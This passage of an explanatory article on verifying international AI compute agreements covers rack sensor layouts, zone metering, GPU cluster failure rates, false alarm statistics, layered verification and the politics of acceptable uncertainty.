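An inspector can get the 10 answers one at a time by checking half of the racks, then half of the suspect half, much like a search down a Merkle tree. Sensors can give them all at once if they cover overlapping groups. With eight racks numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, three sensors are enough:

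| Sensor | Racks covered |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

If rack 5 has changed, sensors A and C raise an alarm and B does not. No change in any other single rack produces this pattern. Rack 0 is not in any group, so the whole-site alarm is still needed to cover it.

The design fails if two racks have changed. Changes in racks 1 and 2 set off sensors C and B, which is the pattern for rack 3, so the verifier would suspect the wrong rack. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* shows how many tests are needed to avoid this confusion. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of changed items when the groups are fixed in advance, but only roughly in proportion to it when each test can depend on the previous result. Installed sensors are fixed in advance, so an inspector who can choose where to look next is valuable even at a site with many sensors.

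### Dividing a site into zones

A simpler arrangement gives each zone of the site its own sensor, with no overlaps. If the verifier divides the 1,024 racks into 32 zones of 32, an alarm in one zone leaves only 32 racks to check.

Zones also make smaller changes detectable. Suppose all chips run the same test program at both readings, and the verifier accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm in each comparison of the whole site. With one meter, the power has to fall by about 1.4 MW to raise an alarm. If the host removes one rack, the chance of an alarm is 1.4%, barely above the 1% chance when nothing has changed.

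With 32 meters, each zone draws about 2.7 MW. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole site at 1%, the rate per zone must be about 0.03%, so the verifier has to set the threshold at 3.4 standard deviations instead of 2.3. But each meter's error is 32 times smaller than that of a single meter for the whole site, so the threshold is 64 kW. Removing one rack lowers the zone's power by 83 kW, which raises an alarm 84% of the time. The zone meters can also detect when the host moves a rack from one zone to another, which leaves the site's total power unchanged.

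Dividing the site further requires more equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping errors relatively small may require a sensor or a network tap for every AI chip in a data centre. That would mean making and installing millions of devices, since Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Installing one sensor per rack would take far fewer devices but leave larger errors.

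Smaller zones also reveal more about the host's work, as meters on each hall or rack do. Daley argues that monitoring should have what he calls filterability, meaning that the host can separate the evidence of compliance from its other secrets and check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Zone readings could partly meet this requirement if the host stored them and gave the verifier only a cryptographic commitment to each one. After a whole-site alarm, the host would open the relevant commitments to show the location of the change. Otherwise the verifier would see only the site total. However, the main reason for having zones is to detect changes too small for the whole-site meter. Those changes wouldn't trigger the alarm, so the verifier would also need to see some zone readings chosen at random.

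### How often maintenance would break a seal

A sealed hall needs a new baseline whenever someone enters to make a repair. Published failure rates from AI clusters give an idea of how often that would happen.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Hardware caused 78% of them, and faulty GPU memory was the most common single cause. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates failure rates from Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions, not all caused by hardware, during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers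 a day.

The 1,024 racks in the example hold 8,192 servers. Even at the lowest of the three rates, they would have about 19 interruptions a day. Many of these don't require anyone to enter the hall. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often restarting the training on the same hardware was enough. It solved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures needed a reset, repair or replacement. Applying these shares to the hall leaves between 5 and 15 failures a day that a restart wouldn't solve, or one every 1.6 to 4.7 hours.

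Some of those failures need only a reset, which staff can often do remotely, so the number of visits would be lower. A few bad servers can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of theirs to seven machines. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, the hall would have 5 to 14 failures a day, which is similar to the earlier range.

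If staff repaired every failure immediately, a baseline for the whole hall would seldom last a working day. With smaller sealed units, each repair invalidates the baseline of only one unit, though the number of repairs stays the same.

| Sealed unit | Number of sensors | Racks to check after an alarm | Average life of a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | 1 | 1,024 | 1.6–4.7 hours |
| Zone of 32 racks | 32 | 32 | 2–6 days |
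| Single rack | 1,024 | 1 | 10–29 weeks |

The host could instead leave failed servers in place and open the hall less often. Microsoft did this in its Natick experiment, which kept servers in a sealed capsule under the sea for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people to bump into equipment or pull out cables. A sealed hall might have some of these advantages, but the failure rates of the AI clusters suggest much larger losses. If 2 to 5% of servers failed each month and nobody repaired them, between 22% and 46% would be out of use after a year.

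Spare servers can replace failed ones for a while. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, models jobs that start with more servers than they need, so that a spare can take over immediately. If 5% of the servers in the example were spares, they would last 11 weeks at 5 failures a day, or 4 weeks at 15. The host would have to buy about 3,300 chips that initially do no work. These would be in addition to the spare capacity that a data centre needs even with regular repairs, which *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) projects at 5 to 20% for larger systems.

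### False alarms and missed changes

A test that runs every hour runs 8,760 times a year. If 1% of tests on an undisturbed site give a false alarm, the verifier will receive about 88 false alarms a year. With 32 zones tested at the same rate, it will receive about 2,800.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The table assumes normally distributed noise and a change that moves the signal by three standard deviations. The last column gives the chance of missing a change that lasts only long enough for the rule to be applied once.

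| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, 1% error rate | 88 | 25% |
| One reading, 0.1% error rate | 9 | 54% |
| One reading, 0.01% error rate | 0.9 | 76% |
| Two readings in a row, each at 1% | 0.9 | 44% |
| Average of four hourly readings, 0.01% error rate | 0.2 | 1% |

Requiring two alarms in a row cuts false alarms as much as the strictest threshold on a single reading but misses fewer changes, because it uses twice as much data. Averaging four readings works better still. But it takes longer, which matters because a host that reverses its change within an hour would affect only one of the four readings.

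A strict threshold is much less likely to miss a lasting change than the table suggests. At an error rate of 0.01%, each hourly test has only a 24% chance of detecting the change, but the chance that all 24 tests in a day miss it is about 0.2%. A verifier worried about chips that disappear for months can therefore choose a strict threshold and wait a day. These calculations assume that the noise in each reading is independent, so they don't cover slow effects such as a warm afternoon.

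When violations are rare, most alarms are false even if the false alarm rate is small. Suppose a brief violation occurs in one of every 10,000 hours, and the verifier uses the 1% threshold. Over 10,000 hours it can expect 100 false alarms and 0.75 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is due to a violation.

In a working data hall, alarms with a real but innocent cause would be a bigger problem. The 5 to 15 repairs a day in the example add up to 1,900 to 5,300 a year, and each would disturb a sensitive radio fingerprint. A better sensor can't remove these alarms, because somebody really has moved something.

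### Cheating, a fault or a mistaken test

When the hash of a model's weights no longer matches the baseline, the cause may be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the test. Repeating the test on a second computer can rule out many test errors. Testers can also check a sealed reference object, such as an untouched container or an unchanged file. If its signal has shifted too, the cause is probably the instrument or the weather.

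Separating a fault from cheating is harder, and can take a long time even for an owner with full access. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues investigated cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. A verifier with only the hash would have seen just a mismatch, which a forbidden model would also have produced.

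Owners can often locate faults quickly. Meta's monitoring tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. These failures stopped the training job, so the test doesn't show how well the tool would find a stolen chip. It does show that when a verifier can't locate a problem, the obstacle is often access rather than technology. The host has the data, but the verifier can't trust the host's software and may not be allowed to see its output.

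The number of alarms can reveal more than any single alarm. If an honest site should produce about nine false alarms a year, 20 or more in a year would occur by chance about once in 1,000 years. The two sides could agree on an expected rate of faults in advance and investigate when the host exceeds it. A careful host could still cheat rarely enough to stay within that rate, so the agreement would also have to allow some investigations when the rate has not been exceeded.

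A verifier that has established a violation may still not know who was responsible. A cloud provider may blame its customer, and a government may blame a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice before an international verifier does. If a provider failed to report its customer, the verifier would have reason to suspect the provider instead. This suspicion is fair only if the provider could have noticed the violation, which is doubtful when customers encrypt their work.

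### What the verifier can do after an alarm

The easiest response to an alarm is to ask the host for an explanation. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts to settle ambiguous cases promptly. Many alarms would match maintenance that the host had declared in advance. But a real repair is also good cover for removing a working chip, and an alarm tells inspectors nothing while a declared repair is under way. If each of 15 repairs a day takes an hour and none overlap, the alarm is useless for 15 hours a day. Doing all repairs in one two-hour period would reduce this to two hours, or 8% of the day, but failed servers would sit idle until then.

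After a legitimate change, the verifier has to take a new trusted record, or baseline. For a radio fingerprint, measuring enough secret challenges for one day would take only about a minute if one challenge in ten is real. But the new baseline includes whatever the host did while the room was open, so an inspector has to watch the repair or count a sample of the chips before the new baseline is recorded. With several repairs a day, inspectors would in effect be on site permanently. After some ambiguous findings, the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly re-establishes a nuclear facility's inventory, which it describes as time-consuming and costly.

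A rapid visit can answer the question the alarm leaves open, if inspectors arrive before the host can reverse any change. Hosts will object that frequent visits are an opportunity for espionage, and a verifier with 88 false alarms a year would have a pretext to visit each time. The host could also refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal can create a presumption of something worse.

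Independent sensors can confirm or dismiss an alarm without a visit. A camera on the door may show that nobody entered, or that a technician carried out one server. Combining sensors can also narrow the location. Suppose the camera shows that an intruder could reach only the 128 racks behind that door, and a meter limits the change to a group of 64 racks. If only eight racks are in both groups, only those eight need checking. The host may object to disclosing more information, and the verifier has to make sure that the sensors don't share a weakness.

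If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe steps. The verifier could inspect more chips or interview more staff at the suspect site, then demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could ask the host to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, which would stop any violation in those clusters but could be very expensive. The parties could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings. These would be meant to deter a host from combining many small doubtful acts into one large violation, but they would sometimes punish an honest host for a faulty sensor.

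### When several methods are better than one

Suppose three methods each miss 20% of violations and give a false alarm in 1% of tests, and their errors are independent. A verifier that acts on any single alarm misses only 0.8% of violations (0.2³), but its false alarm rate rises to about 3%. If it acts only when at least two methods raise an alarm, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.03%, and it misses about 10% of violations, half as many as with one method.

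A shared weakness can cancel most of this benefit. If there is a 5% chance that the host has defeated all three methods at once, for example by corrupting the computer that collects their readings, the share of missed violations is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

instead of 0.8%. Adding more methods that send their readings to the same computer could never reduce it below 5%.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

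| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Current features can probably be broken, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Complete coverage requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments check whether power use and other readings fit the declared work | Small violations can disappear within the measurement error |
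| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

More layers don't help if they all miss the same task. The verifier has to check that declared work is reported accurately, that it complies with the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. If the chances of detecting a violation in these four areas are 99%, 99%, 95% and 60%, a well-informed host will cheat in the last, so the overall chance of detection is about 60%, however good the other checks are. A host might also commit a small violation in each area, so Baker and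 colleagues suggest setting the limits for individual checks below the overall limit.

Some of the layers also share weaknesses. Chips that refuse to run forbidden work could make undeclared clusters useless, but the verifier would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably using satellites and human sources. The tap and sensor layers both need analysis equipment that each side trusts. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence all weaken if a host can limit a project to a few loyal people under surveillance. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 712 for Gemini, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a project.

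The dependence can also help the verifier. Defeating a chip's security features takes engineers, any of whom might report it, so a whistleblower programme makes attacking the technical layers riskier. Unlike a whole-site alarm, an employee's report may also include what changed, where, and on whose orders.

The claim that the layers are independent is still largely untested, as are many of the technologies. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and attacks by expert teams. These tests would be more useful if the teams tried to defeat several layers at once, since testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal a weakness they share.

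### Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable

Daley argues that no measurement can determine when verification is good enough. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers and political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the test ban negotiations, experts knew that an underground explosion in a large enough cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. How much this would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

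The hourly test above can be used to compare the two limits in dispute, three and seven inspections a year, but there is no statistical reason to prefer one. If the verifier visits after every alarm and wants false alarms alone to cause at most seven visits a year on average, it needs a false-alarm rate of 0.08% and will miss 56% of the one-hour changes. With a limit of three visits, it needs a rate of 0.03% and will miss 65%.

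A verifier could try to calculate the detection rate it needs from the host's incentives. If the host would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L by getting caught, it should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds G / (G + L). This threshold is 10% when L is nine times G, and rises to 90% when the ratio is reversed. But governments disagree about both values. Daley thinks a large enough lead in AI could give a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case the gain might outweigh any penalty.

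Baker is more optimistic about what technical preparation can achieve. He argues that, with secure and private ways to inspect chips, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. Almost all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. On this view, better methods make agreement easier because they give more assurance for the same loss of secrecy.

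Daley thinks better methods can also make agreement harder. More powerful analysis lets a verifier infer more secrets from the same data, so the host restricts access. The restrictions leave more uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. He recommends running joint technical tests before governments commit to their positions, and reporting the remaining uncertainty with the results.

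The history of nuclear test bans gives some support to both. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations has had no known major failure. But Baker noted in 2023 that the treaty was not on track to enter into force. Unless it does, inspectors cannot use its on-site inspections, which could determine what caused an ambiguous signal.
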